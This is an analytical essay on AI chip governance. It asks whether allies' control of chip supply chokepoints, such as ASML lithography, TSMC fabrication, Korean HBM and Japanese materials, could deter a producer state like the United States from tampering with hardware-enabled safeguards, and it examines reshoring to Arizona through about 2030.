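# Could Chip-Supply Interdependence Deter a Producer State from Tampering with AI Chips?

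## The question and the concepts it rests on

Advanced AI chips are the processors companies use to train and run large AI models. No country makes them alone. American firms design most of them and a Taiwanese firm fabricates them. Making them also requires Dutch lithography machines, Japanese materials and Korean memory. All of these suppliers depend in turn on American software, components and customers. Researchers have proposed building safeguards into the chips so that governments can hold each other to agreements about AI. For instance, a chip might report its location, count its calculations, or stop working when its license expires.

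Such an agreement would have to bind the countries that make the chips as well as the countries that buy them. Suppose that the United States and a dozen other governments agree to cap the largest training runs, and that the chips in every member's data centers record how much they compute. A few years later, engineers in a partner country show that chips in American government facilities run altered firmware and report only a third of their computation. No international court or agency could do much about it. The UN Security Council can impose penalties in principle, but the United States could veto them. The partners could, however, cut off supplies. The Netherlands could stop shipping lithography machines, and Taiwan could stop shipping chips. Would that prospect deter a government from tampering, or would officials in Washington assume, perhaps correctly, that their allies would never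 do it?

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chips with programmable built-in safeguards, acknowledges that no verification mechanism can physically stop anyone from breaking a rule. Compliance has to come from some threat outside the chip, and the study's leading example is a block on further chip sales to the offender. That works well enough against a customer, but if the offender designs the chips, the block has to come from someone further up the supply chain.

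### Governed chips and two ways to tamper with them

A *governed AI chip* has built-in safeguards that, under a rule or agreement, report, verify or limit how its owner uses it. A *producer state* is one whose firms control an essential step in making advanced AI chips. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all qualify. The United States is the hard case for deterrence because it is central to the industry and protects most of the others militarily.

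Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a "Secure Chips Agreement" along these lines. The latest AI chips are made entirely inside the states that would join, so those states could require every new chip to have location checks, networking limits, or controls that need several parties' consent.

Most of this hardware doesn't exist yet. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorted 20 proposed mechanisms by how close engineers are to building them, and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. For example, Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering of computation would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough of the world's chips. Any claim about tampering with governed chips is therefore partly a forecast, based on analogies to other technologies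 rather than direct evidence.

Ansari's engineering detail gives some idea of what tampering might look like. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that first shipped in 2022, already contains counters that track its operations, and adapting them would be the cheapest way to build a meter. That meter would also be the weakest against a determined adversary, because the designers intended the counters for debugging and firmware can access them. A government with leverage over the firm that writes the firmware would have little need to open the chip to tamper with them.

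Tampering comes in two kinds:

- A producer state can secretly weaken the safeguards on chips *it uses*, so that its own laboratories or armed forces exceed limits that everyone else observes. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) gives the motive plainly: covert evasion could bring significant economic or military advantages.
- It can plant hidden access or hidden controls in chips *it supplies to others*. Here the gain is intelligence, or the ability to switch off somebody else's data center. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists this worry under "untrusted supply chains": the party doing the verifying may not trust the firms that designed and made the chip.

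A state has more reason to punish a producer for hiding a switch in chips it imported than for weakening the safeguards on chips the producer keeps in its own buildings. The hidden switch affects the importing state directly, while the harm from weakened safeguards is spread across all the producer's partners.

Ansari argues that the sensible standard for governed chips is *tamper-evident* hardware, modeled on nuclear inspections, because nobody can promise a chip that a nation-state cannot break. That seems right, but evidence of tampering deters a government only if the government expects someone to act on it.

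### Dependence as a source of power

Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) is the standard starting point for the idea that trade gives one country power over another. In a 2026 essay on the book's revival, the economist Barry Eichengreen highlights its "influence effect", by which a dominant state can arrange its trade so that an interruption hurts its partners more than itself. The threat to interrupt trade then gives that state influence, even if nobody states it.

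Keohane and Nye (2012) defined this idea more precisely in *Power and Interdependence*, first published in 1977. Countries are interdependent when breaking off the relationship would harm both sides, and the side that would lose less can use the difference in bargaining. Heavy trade alone isn't enough, because a country that imports all of its oil depends on continued supply in a way that a country importing the same value of furs and perfume does not.

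Keohane and Nye then divide dependence into sensitivity and vulnerability. *Sensitivity* is the harm a shock does to a country before it changes its policies in response. *Vulnerability* is the harm that remains after it has had time to adjust. Take two countries that each import 35 percent of their oil. A price rise hurts both equally at first. If one can switch to domestic energy at moderate cost and the other can't, only the second is seriously vulnerable. By the same reasoning, Keohane and Nye argue that importing about 85 percent of its bauxite, the ore of aluminum, doesn't by itself show that the United States was vulnerable. That also depends on how much money and time substitutes would take.

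Market-share figures for chips need the same caution. A company's monopoly on a certain machine is evidence of sensitivity, but vulnerability depends on how long the cut-off state would need to build or buy an alternative, and on what it can do meanwhile with the chips it already has.

Keohane and Nye's example of the grain trade between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1972–75 shows that a country can be highly sensitive but less vulnerable than its trading partner. Soviet purchases drove American grain prices up sharply, so American sensitivity was high. But the United States had tolerable alternatives to selling, such as storing grain or giving more food aid, whereas the Soviet alternative to buying was to slaughter livestock and eat less meat. The United States was therefore less vulnerable. Keohane and Nye add that it could use grain as a weapon only as long as the government,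 and not the interest groups that profited from the trade, controlled the policy, a condition that applies fully to chips.

Hirschman (1978), in *Beyond asymmetry*, objected to inferring power from dependence alone and faulted his own book for ignoring the forces that counteract it. The weaker country may want its freedom more than the stronger one wants to dominate it, and may concentrate all its diplomacy on a relationship that gets only part of the stronger one's attention. A small ally might therefore care enough about a backdoor in its data centers to push back against the United States, but it might also hold back because it cares even more about American military protection.

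*Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* used bargaining theory to take the objection further. Being less dependent does not by itself bring political concessions. Trading economic goods for concessions makes sense only if both sides are better off than they would be bargaining over the economic gains alone. So an ally with strong bargaining power over chips might rationally use it to get better prices or lower tariffs, and leave the safeguards out of the negotiation.

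### Hubs, panopticons and chokepoints

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) analyzes interdependence in networks, whereas Keohane and Nye focused mostly on pairs of countries. Most of the vocabulary that people now use for chip controls comes from this article.

Their account begins with firms rather than governments. A network consists of nodes (banks, exchanges, factories) and the ties between them. New entrants tend to attach themselves to nodes that already have many ties, because a service is worth more when everyone else uses it and because the busiest nodes learn fastest. Over time a few nodes become *hubs* through which most traffic passes. No single user can easily leave, since leaving is worthwhile only if the others leave too. All this can happen without anyone intending a political effect. But the hubs are disproportionately in the United States and other rich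 economies, whose governments may notice the leverage this gives them.

The state can then gather information from other people's traffic that passes through points it controls (the *panopticon effect*). It can also shut others out of the network by closing such a point (the *chokepoint effect*).

SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to send each other payment instructions, shows both. European and American banks founded it in 1973, with headquarters near Brussels, partly to avoid depending on a rival system owned by a single New York bank. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed its records. SWIFT had refused similar requests in the 1990s, but it kept a mirror data center in Virginia, and this time it complied. American investigators used the data to trace terrorist finance for years.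 In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, barred SWIFT from serving listed Iranian banks. SWIFT disconnected them, and Iran's negotiators made reconnection a top priority in the nuclear talks that followed.

Farrell and Newman set two conditions for this kind of power. The state must have physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, and it must have domestic institutions able to use it. The European Union had jurisdiction over SWIFT but largely lacked the institutions. It had no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office, and it acted against Iran only when its members agreed unanimously, under US prodding. The United States lacked the institutions to use its power over the internet. It could spy on an enormous share of the world's traffic through American companies, but it had no legal means of ordering those companies to cut other countries off, and little desire to create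 one.

In all of these cases, the state at the center of a network puts pressure on others. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article on export controls against China, quotes Farrell and Newman's later image of Washington as "a spider at the heart of a global web". To deter American tampering, other states in the network would need to be able to put pressure on Washington.

The theory partly allows for that. Whoever has jurisdiction over a hub has power over it, and the chip industry has several hubs outside the United States. Farrell and Newman accept that smaller states can be disruptive, and that states which share control of a network's hubs may have to coordinate to use them. They also think America's West European allies are the states most likely to control key nodes or build alternatives. But they describe a gradual defection, in which allies drift away from American networks they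 no longer trust. Their article contains no example of a sudden refusal to supply the United States.

SWIFT's response to US sanctions on Iran is a discouraging precedent. In 2018 the United States left the Iran nuclear deal and threatened SWIFT with sanctions. The European Union objected, but SWIFT, a European organization under European law, still dropped the main Iranian banks. Jurisdiction over a hub gives a government less control when the firm that runs the hub is more afraid of another government.

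War on the Rocks (2026) comes closer to arguing for deterrence through chips. It argues that what states trade matters more than how much, and that the production network behind the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC works as a deterrent because it contains chokepoints with no substitute. But the argument is about deterring China, and the chokepoints are in supply chains that the West leads. It can't simply be carried over to the question of whether the same network would deter the United States, with its allies on the other side.

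### How long a chokepoint lasts

Farrell and Newman built their theory on finance and data, and the main criticism of it starts from the fact that chips are physical goods. *Weaponizing Interdependence & Global Value Chains* (Fuller, 2022), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, studied two chokepoints in the American campaign against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei: chip-design software and chipmaking machines. Fuller argues that a map of the network shows who is at the center today, but little about whether that position will survive its use as a weapon.

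He proposes analyzing the value chain instead, meaning the sequence of firms that add something to the product and the terms on which they deal with each other. How durable a chokepoint is then depends on three things: the kind of link between the firms, how many groups of firms steer the chain (its "polarity"), and the companies' own interests once governments start interfering. Those interests change as the chokepoint is used as a weapon. A supplier that loses a large customer to export controls has a strong incentive to look for a lawful way around them, and the customer has a strong incentive to finance a replacement.

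Fuller's related paper, *Technology and Economic Statecraft*, is more specific about the links. Fuller argues that platforms everyone uses are hard to displace. Suppliers with "relational" ties to their customers are also hard to displace, because a would-be rival has no access to the close working relationships in which know-how passes back and forth. A supplier that sells a standard item at arm's length lacks this protection. Fuller cautions that this way of predicting robustness works well only in certain industries.

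Other critics are blunter. CNAS (2023), a Washington defense think tank, used semiconductors to illustrate how hard it is to weaponize a supply chain. The Stimson Center's *The "Chokepoint" Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* attacks the assumption that technology value chains contain any usable chokepoints. Its example is Nvidia, which was sending another line of chips designed to comply with the rules to Chinese customers for testing about a month after the US Commerce Secretary called for tougher controls.

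Farrell is closer to these critics than he seems. In a November 2022 interview with Japan Spotlight, he reserved the term "weaponized interdependence" for cases where the target has no good alternative supplier. He excluded China's hold on rare earths because other countries could process them if they accepted the mess and the danger, and he doubted that other sectors would be as centralized as finance. He also described how the first American restrictions on Huawei backfired. They covered goods with more than a set share of American technology, which hurt American firms while foreign ones kept selling. Washington then had to use the Foreign Direct Product Rule to restrict foreign-made products as well.

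The criticism applies more strongly to allies who might want to punish the United States than it does to Washington. American controls on China leaked even though they were backed by a large export-control bureaucracy and a rule that covers American technology abroad. An ally would have less capacity to enforce a cut-off, and its target would be the country with the most money and expertise to spend on substitutes. The threat would still carry some weight, since some steps in chipmaking might take a very long time to replace, but it would last only until the United States had a substitute, which would take longer for some steps than for others.

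### A test for deterrence

These ideas fit into one inequality. A producer state that weighs costs against gains will hold back from tampering if

d × a × C > B

Here *B* is what the state gains by tampering, and *C* is what it would lose from a supply cut-off. The chance of convincing exposure is *d*, where "convincing" means the evidence would persuade governments other than the one that found it. The chance that someone cuts supply once that evidence is out is *a*.

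The left side is an expected cost that depends on several conditions. A state other than the offender has to hold a chokepoint, and someone has to detect the tampering and prove it. The cut-off has to hurt the offender soon enough to matter. The punisher has to withstand the offender's counter-pressure, and a government has to decide to go ahead knowing all this. Because the terms multiply, the expected cost is zero if any of these conditions fails completely. Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect bears on *d* and their chokepoint effect on *C*. Their point about domestic institutions bears on *a*, as does Hirschman's about will and attention.

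The numbers in this example are all invented. Suppose that tampering is worth $10 billion to the producer state, that a complete cut-off would cost it $200 billion, and that the chance of convincing exposure is one in two. The table varies the other quantities.

| Threat (all figures invented) | d | a | C ($bn) | Expected cost ($bn) | Exceeds B = 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete cut-off, determined allies | 0.5 | 0.50 | 200 | 50 | Yes |
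| Complete cut-off, reluctant allies | 0.5 | 0.02 | 200 | 2 | No |
| The same, at twice the cost | 0.5 | 0.02 | 400 | 4 | No |
| The same, with certain exposure | 1.0 | 0.02 | 200 | 4 | No |
| Partial cut-off, less reluctant allies | 0.5 | 0.40 | 60 | 12 | Yes |

If allies are reluctant, a $200 billion punishment has an expected cost of only $2 billion, so the state tampers. Neither doubling the damage nor perfect detection would change that decision. In this example, a complete cut-off deters tampering only if *a* exceeds 10 percent.

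In the last row, a threat less than a third as large deters more because governments are more likely to carry it out. The more a cut-off hurts the offender, the more it tends to hurt the punisher through lost sales and retaliation, so *a* falls as *C* rises. A delay in spare parts might deter more than an embargo that nobody expects to happen.

Having several chokepoint holders would raise *a* by less than if each decided independently. Five countries that each had an independent 2 percent chance of cutting supply would bring the chance that at least one does so to about 9.6 percent, which is almost enough. But each country would be watching the others, and much of its reluctance comes from the fear of standing alone against Washington.

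The inequality counts only the supply cut-off, but a government might also hold back for other reasons, such as lost chip sales or the collapse of an agreement it values. Its decision also depends on its own *estimate* of *d* and *a*, which may be badly wrong in either direction. *B* need not be a sum of money, and if a government believes that a secret lead in AI would decide a war, no plausible delay in spare parts will outweigh that benefit.

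## Who depends on whom to make an AI chip

A supply cut-off can hurt the United States only if some other state controls a step that American firms can't do without. According to *Mutual Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain*, from the European economists' network EconPol, nine core countries dominate the trade in chip materials and equipment, including Germany, Japan, the United States and the Netherlands. EconPol also estimates that about 70 countries took part in semiconductor-related trade in 2022, worth about $1.2 trillion. Chipmaking countries evidently buy a great deal from each other, but these totals don't show which purchases a country could do without. Those are easier to identify by following one chip through production.

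### One accelerator, from design to server

The processor in Nvidia's GB300 is an AI accelerator, the industry's name for an AI chip. Saleem (July 2026) reported in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* that TSMC had made some of the first of these processors in Arizona, so the GB300 is about as American as any advanced AI chip today. It still depends on Taiwan, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

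Nvidia's engineers begin with design software because the processor has more than 200 billion transistors, too many to place and wire by hand. Programs from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens place and wire them, then check the layout against the factory's rules. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) describes this software as overwhelmingly American. Siemens is German, but most of its chip-design business was an American company until 2017. Every ally that designs advanced chips depends on this software, and none could cut off the United States' access to it.

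The factory receives the design as a set of masks, plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. Two Japanese firms, Hoya and AGC, make nearly all the blank plates for the finest layers. A third Japanese firm, Lasertec, makes the machines that inspect the masks for those layers, using the same kind of light that later prints the layers on the chip. Japanese firms also supply much of the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the pattern, and Tokyo Electron sells most of the machines that spread and develop it.

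Japan's share of the silicon wafers on which chips are made is harder to establish. Industry estimates usually give the two big Japanese producers a little over half of the market. *The Global Microchip Conflict*, a study from the Indian think tank ORF, puts Japan's share at roughly 90 percent, which looks too high because German, Taiwanese and Korean firms all make wafers on a large scale.

The factory prints the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. A laser from the German firm Trumpf hits tin droplets tens of thousands of times a second, turning them into a plasma that emits light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Ordinary lenses would absorb this light, so mirrors from Zeiss, another German firm, direct it to the mask and then to the wafer. ASML in the Netherlands assembles the machine and is the only company that sells one. Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor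 Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, points out that an ASML division in San Diego, which grew out of the American firm Cymer, develops and builds the light source. The Dutch monopoly therefore depends on an American component, which also gives the US government legal authority over the whole machine.

TSMC repeats the cycle of coating, printing and etching for dozens of layers, which takes months. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research supply much of the other equipment. Taiwan accounts for more than 90 percent of leading-edge production, according to ORF. The market analyst Zavier Wong told AFP in October 2026 that "every leading AI chip still runs through" TSMC's factories (The Straits Times, *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter*, 2026).

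Chips from a finished wafer must still be packaged before they can be used as accelerators. For the GB300's processor, TSMC mounts two large pieces of silicon next to eight stacks of memory on a shared base with extremely fine wiring, a process it calls CoWoS. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said that packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth. The package then sits on a small board of many layers, and the Japanese food company Ajinomoto makes almost all of the insulating film between the layers.

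The memory stacks are *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which sits beside the processor so that data has only a few millimeters to travel. Three companies make it in large quantities. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix at 50 percent of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33 percent and the American firm Micron at 18 percent. Contract manufacturers then build the packages into servers, which firms in several countries can do.

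| Step | Main suppliers and share | Nearest substitute | Rough time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens; overwhelmingly American | Smaller Western and Chinese tools | 5–10 years for an ally; the United States has no need to |
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | None on sale | 10 years or more |
| EUV mirrors and lasers | Zeiss and Trumpf, sole suppliers to ASML | None on sale | 10 years or more |
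| EUV mask blanks and mask inspection | Hoya, AGC, Lasertec; nearly all | Less capable inspection tools from KLA (US) | 3–5 years |
| Photoresist and coating machines | Mostly Japanese | American and European chemical and tool firms | 2–5 years |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu and Sumco, a little over half | GlobalWafers (Taiwan), Siltronic (Germany), SK Siltron (Korea) | 1–3 years |
| Packaging film | Ajinomoto, almost all | Other Japanese chemical firms | 2–4 years |
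| Leading-edge fabrication | Taiwan, over 90% | Samsung, Intel | About 5 years |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, most of it | Intel, Amkor | 2–4 years |
| HBM | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | Each other | About a year for part of the orders |

Most of the times in the last column are rough guesses based on how long comparable plants and products have taken, and some could be wrong by a factor of two. The five years for fabrication is Wei's figure. He told analysts that a customer moving to a new foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, has to learn its technology, try it on test chips, then wait while the foundry builds capacity and raises output. He was answering a question about losing customers to Samsung and Intel, so he had reason to make the move sound slow. A customer with no other choice might also accept a worse chip sooner. The best guide for EUV is that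 ASML worked on the technology for roughly two decades before chipmakers used it in volume, although a second entrant would at least know that it can work.

### Steps in series and steps in parallel

Lithography, fabrication, packaging and memory are steps in *series*. An accelerator needs all of them, and plenty of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another. The three memory makers are in *parallel*, because each can supply the same step. Suppose that S₁, S₂ and so on are the numbers of accelerators that the supply of each input would allow. Output is then

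Q = min(S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ)

With enough silicon for 100 accelerators, packaging for 80 and memory for 120, the industry can ship 80, and more memory wouldn't help. Now suppose that a supplier with market share m withdraws from one of these steps, and that its rivals can expand by a share r. If the step could previously support S₀ accelerators, it can now support

S = S₀ × (1 − m + r)

For a sole supplier, m is 1 and r is 0 until someone builds a substitute, so S falls to zero. Q then falls to zero too, however much the other steps can produce. For one supplier among several, the damage depends on how much spare capacity the others have. If they can make up the whole loss, the only damage is that buyers pay more.

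In a market with just enough memory for 100 accelerators and no stocks or spare capacity, losing Micron would leave enough for about 82, losing Samsung about 67, and losing SK Hynix about 50, based on Counterpoint Research's market shares. Real losses would be smaller, but perhaps not by much at present. In February 2026, TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, expected Nvidia to use all three makers for the memory in Rubin, the successor to the GB300's generation, partly because none of them could meet the demand alone. According to IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, revenue from DRAM, the type of memory chip that goes into HBM, was nearly five times higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Most of that increase came from higher prices, since shipments rose only about 4 percent from the previous quarter. Counterpoint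 expects the major new factories to start only in 2028. So if SK Hynix refused to sell today, fewer accelerators would be made, and they would cost more.

The loss wouldn't last, though. Samsung's share of the HBM market rose from 15 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 33 percent a year later, while SK Hynix's fell from 64 percent to 50. TrendForce reported that Samsung was aiming for about 38 percent by the end of 2026. Customers can evidently move a large part of their orders within about a year, once a rival's product passes their tests. If Wei is roughly right, moving to another foundry takes several times as long.

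That limits the leverage of any one memory company, but the Korean government has authority over two of them. SK Hynix and Samsung together make about 83 percent of the world's HBM, so if both stopped, only Micron's 18 percent and whatever it could add would remain. Ordinary memory lines would help a little, but Micron had just 21 percent of all DRAM in the third quarter of 2026, against 67 percent for the two Korean firms, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). South Korea therefore comes close to being a *chokepoint holder*, a state with legal authority over a product that has no ready substitute, even though neither company is a chokepoint by itself.

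Micron is also only a partly American alternative, because it makes most of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan. Those governments could restrict much of its production if they joined Seoul. Some memory suppliers depend on TSMC for HBM base dies, the logic chips at the bottom of the stacks. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei listed these dies among the uses of the company's 3-nanometer process. Memory suppliers that compete with each other may therefore rely on the same factory.

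ASML and TSMC hold stronger positions because each is the only supplier, or nearly the only one, at a step that production can't skip. TSMC makes the chips, so deliveries would stop if it halted production. ASML makes machines that produce chips for years, so refusing new orders would mainly keep chipmakers from expanding. A halt in Taiwan would therefore hurt sooner, though a halt in the Netherlands would be harder to get around.

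An input's price is a poor guide to the leverage it gives. Ajinomoto's film is a tiny part of an accelerator's cost, but no accelerator of this design ships without it. However, cheap materials are relatively easy to stockpile. When conflict in the Middle East threatened supplies in April 2026, TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said the company bought specialty chemicals and gases, including helium, from several suppliers in different regions and kept safety stocks. If the Japanese government stopped shipments of a chemical, its target might already have months of supply in storage and a contract with a second supplier. Stopping shipments of mask blanks or film would be more likely to work, because the nearest alternative supplier is often Japanese too.

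### Interlocking chokepoints as a deterrent

In their War on the Rocks essay, which argued that chokepoints matter more than trade volume, Pham and Scholten build a theory of deterrence on this structure. They first point out that trade may not prevent war, even though it makes fighting costly, because a state can often find other customers or seize what it used to buy. Russia redirected its energy exports after 2022 with manageable disruption, and it could get much of what it wanted in Ukraine, such as gas and farmland, by taking territory.

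TSMC's factories would be of little use to an invader because they need Dutch machines, German optics, American software and Japanese chemicals, which the invader wouldn't capture. Pham and Scholten argue that if TSMC could run on Taiwanese inputs alone, China would have more reason to invade, because it could seize the factories and jump to the technological frontier. They call the interdependence a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together. They also cite reports that ASML and TSMC can disable the most advanced machines remotely.

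The peer-reviewed study behind the essay, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), tests the idea with qualitative comparative analysis, a method that compares cases to find combinations of conditions that go with a given outcome. The cases are international crises, and the outcome is whether they escalated. A separate case study covers semiconductors and relations between Taipei, Beijing and Washington. The study concludes that, on the whole, global value chains promote peace.

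This is fairly weak evidence that chips deter war. The method can show that some conditions tend to occur together, but not how much a particular chokepoint lowers the chance of war. In the semiconductor case, China hasn't invaded Taiwan, but American forces and the difficulty of crossing the Taiwan Strait could explain that just as well as chips could.

Even if the theory is right about China, only part of it carries over to a supply-chain member that tampers with chips, though the point about substitutes does. Pham and Scholten argue that a country exporting $10 billion of ordinary steel is far more vulnerable than one exporting $1 billion of irreplaceable lithography optics. That reasoning applies as much to an ally's leverage over Washington as to anyone's leverage over Beijing.

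The point about conquest does not apply to tampering, because an invasion of Taiwan would stop production without any government having to impose a penalty. Shipments would end, engineers would stop work, and ASML would be unlikely to send technicians to help the occupiers. After American tampering, chips would keep arriving in American data centers until the Taiwanese or Dutch government ordered a stop. The chance that someone cuts supply, *a* in the previous section's inequality, would therefore be close to 1 for a Chinese invasion, but for American tampering it could be anything, including almost zero.

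The supply chain also depends on American firms, which write the design software and build much of the equipment. A partner that broke the chain to punish Washington could therefore bring its own industry to a halt. Pham and Scholten see this mutual need as what holds the partners together. It may well discourage them from harming each other, but it also discourages them from punishing each other.

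The United States would also be better able than China to withstand a halt. Pham and Scholten cite figures showing that it has 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power, against about 15 percent for China, although they note that the Federal Reserve considers the data uncertain. The United States can also persuade those who control the chokepoints to build factories there.

But a government might be easier to deter from tampering with chips than from invading. A government that starts a war for territory has usually accepted that it could suffer enormous losses. In most cases, altering the firmware on some of its chips brings a smaller gain, which a year of late deliveries might outweigh.

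### What is moving to the United States

*Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* warns in its conclusion that reshoring, or bringing production home, can unintentionally harm peace. The same reasoning applies to tampering, because an ally has much less power to withhold a production step once it takes place in the United States.

Until recently, TSMC's chokepoint was in effect Taiwan's too, but the company's Arizona factories change that. Farrell and Newman's first condition for using a hub was jurisdiction over it, and the United States has jurisdiction over a factory in Phoenix whoever owns it. Taiwan's government could still put pressure on the parent company, whose engineers and research are mostly in Taiwan, but the US government could order the plant to keep running. TSMC could keep its near-monopoly for decades while Taiwan lost much of its leverage over the United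 States.

Chip production has begun moving to the United States, but packaging still happens abroad. *TSMC Arizona now produces Nvidia's next-gen Blackwell chips for AI, supercomputers* (Marquez, 2025) reported in October 2025 that TSMC was ramping up production of wafers for Blackwell, the chip generation that includes the GB300. The Arizona processors that Saleem described in July 2026 still flew to Taiwan for packaging, and *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026) also reported that crucial packaging steps remained offshore. For now, Taiwan could therefore cut off the supply of American-made chips too, by not sending them back.

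TSMC plans to close this gap by 2029. A senior TSMC executive said in April 2026 that the company planned to offer CoWoS and three-dimensional stacking in Arizona by then, according to 聯合新聞網's Taiwanese news report *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用 為海外首座先進封裝廠*. The packaging company Amkor expects to start production at its own Arizona plant in early 2028. Tariffs give chip buyers another reason to want packaging in the United States, since 聯合新聞網 puts the duty on chips that return from packaging in Taiwan at 15 percent or more.

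| Plant | Product | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first factory | 4-nanometer chips | In production |
| TSMC Arizona, second factory | 3-nanometer chips | Volume production from the third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, third factory | 2-nanometer family | Equipment arrives from September 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, fourth factory | 2-nanometer family | Early site work in 2026 |
| Amkor, Arizona | Packaging | Early 2028 |
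| TSMC Arizona, packaging plant | CoWoS and 3D stacking | By 2029 |
| Micron, Idaho | DRAM | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| SK Hynix, Indiana | HBM packaging | Second half of 2028 |

*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the equipment date for the third factory and puts the start of equipment installation at the second factory in the fourth quarter of 2026. Volume production at the second factory should follow in the third quarter of 2027, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese-language report on TSMC's October 2026 earnings call. If the third factory takes about as long to fit out, it could be in production in the second half of 2028.

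TSMC's 3-nanometer process went into production in Taiwan in late 2022, nearly five years before its planned start in Arizona. The 2-nanometer process started in Taiwan in late 2025, so Arizona's lag might shrink to about three years. TSMC says it launches each new process in Taiwan because the factory has to work closely with the research teams there, and it plans to start the next one, A14, in 2028. The lag matters less for AI chips because accelerators often use a process that has been running for a few years. The GB300, for example, uses a refined version of a process TSMC introduced in 2020.

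In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona plans, bringing the total to $265 billion, so money is not the obvious constraint. Wei guessed that the new money would pay for four or more additional plants, but he told analysts he had no firm schedule because it would depend on the market and on customers. According to 张, Wei said in October that TSMC was also looking at sites in Texas and talking to Elon Musk's Terafab project about using its capacity, on the condition that TSMC ran the factory.

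TSMC is expanding even faster at home. It plans 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, compared with five or six abroad, not all of them in the United States. In 2025, it expected Arizona to have about 30 percent of its capacity at 2 nanometers and below once it finished the plants it had already announced. Most of that capacity would still be outside the United States, but Arizona would make a lot of advanced chips.

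The American and Taiwanese governments support the move. Under a deal they announced in January 2026, Taiwanese companies were to invest $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan's government was to offer another $250 billion in credit guarantees. The United States lowered its general tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15 percent and promised better tariff terms to chipmakers that build there. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, said the aim was to bring 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to America. Taiwan's chief negotiator, Cheng Li-chiun, called that impossible. Her government has an obvious interest in keeping the supply chain, which is its best protection, but TSMC's construction plans suggest that the 40 percent target is indeed out of reach this decade.

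Korean memory production is moving to the United States much less. SK Hynix's plant in Indiana will stack and package HBM, but the company still plans to make the memory chips in South Korea. If Seoul blocked exports of those chips, the Indiana plant could have nothing to stack. Samsung's large project in Texas is for processors, with no plans for memory. Only Micron is building full-scale memory production in the United States, starting in Idaho and later in New York.

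American efforts in lithography are at a much earlier stage. In December 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to put up to $150 million into xLight, a Californian startup that wants to generate EUV light with a particle accelerator. But xLight is designing its light source to work with ASML's machines, where it would replace the one major part that already comes from the United States. Another startup, Substrate, wants to bypass ASML by printing chips with X-rays. When it announced this plan in October 2025, it showed sample images and hoped to be making chips by 2028, but sample images are a long way from a machine that prints thousands of wafers a week without faults.

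### Which dependences could end by 2030

The United States' dependence on Taiwan for packaging is the dependence most likely to end. If Amkor and TSMC keep to their schedules and then need a year or so to raise output, by about 2030 chips made in Arizona could become finished accelerators without leaving the country. Competition might bring that date forward. Wei welcomed the prospect of other firms' packaging, such as Intel's EMIB-T, relieving some of the demand on TSMC's, because TSMC would then sell more wafers. Once American-made chips could be packaged in the United States, Taiwan could no longer stop them halfway through production, and its most immediate leverage would be limited to the chips it makes at home.

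Fabrication will probably be only partly independent by then. The second and third Arizona factories should be able to make the kind of processor Nvidia sells today, and Samsung and Intel are also building or running advanced factories in the United States. But American firms want far more chips than these plants could supply. Wei expected strong demand to last until 2029 or 2030, and TSMC says it takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and reach full output. A Taiwanese cut-off in 2030 would still hurt the American AI industry badly.

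It might hurt the American *government* much less. An administration that has tampered with safeguards needs only enough chips for its own laboratories and armed forces, a fraction of what commercial data centers buy. It could reserve the Arizona output for those uses and let private customers wait. Nvidia and the cloud companies would protest, perhaps effectively, but a president who had secretly broken an agreement to gain a military lead might well accept that.

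Without South Korea, the United States would depend mostly on Micron for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Micron would have to multiply its output several times, but its market share fell from 21 percent in mid-2025 to 18 percent a year later. New factories in Idaho could supply a reserve for government use by 2030, but probably not the whole industry.

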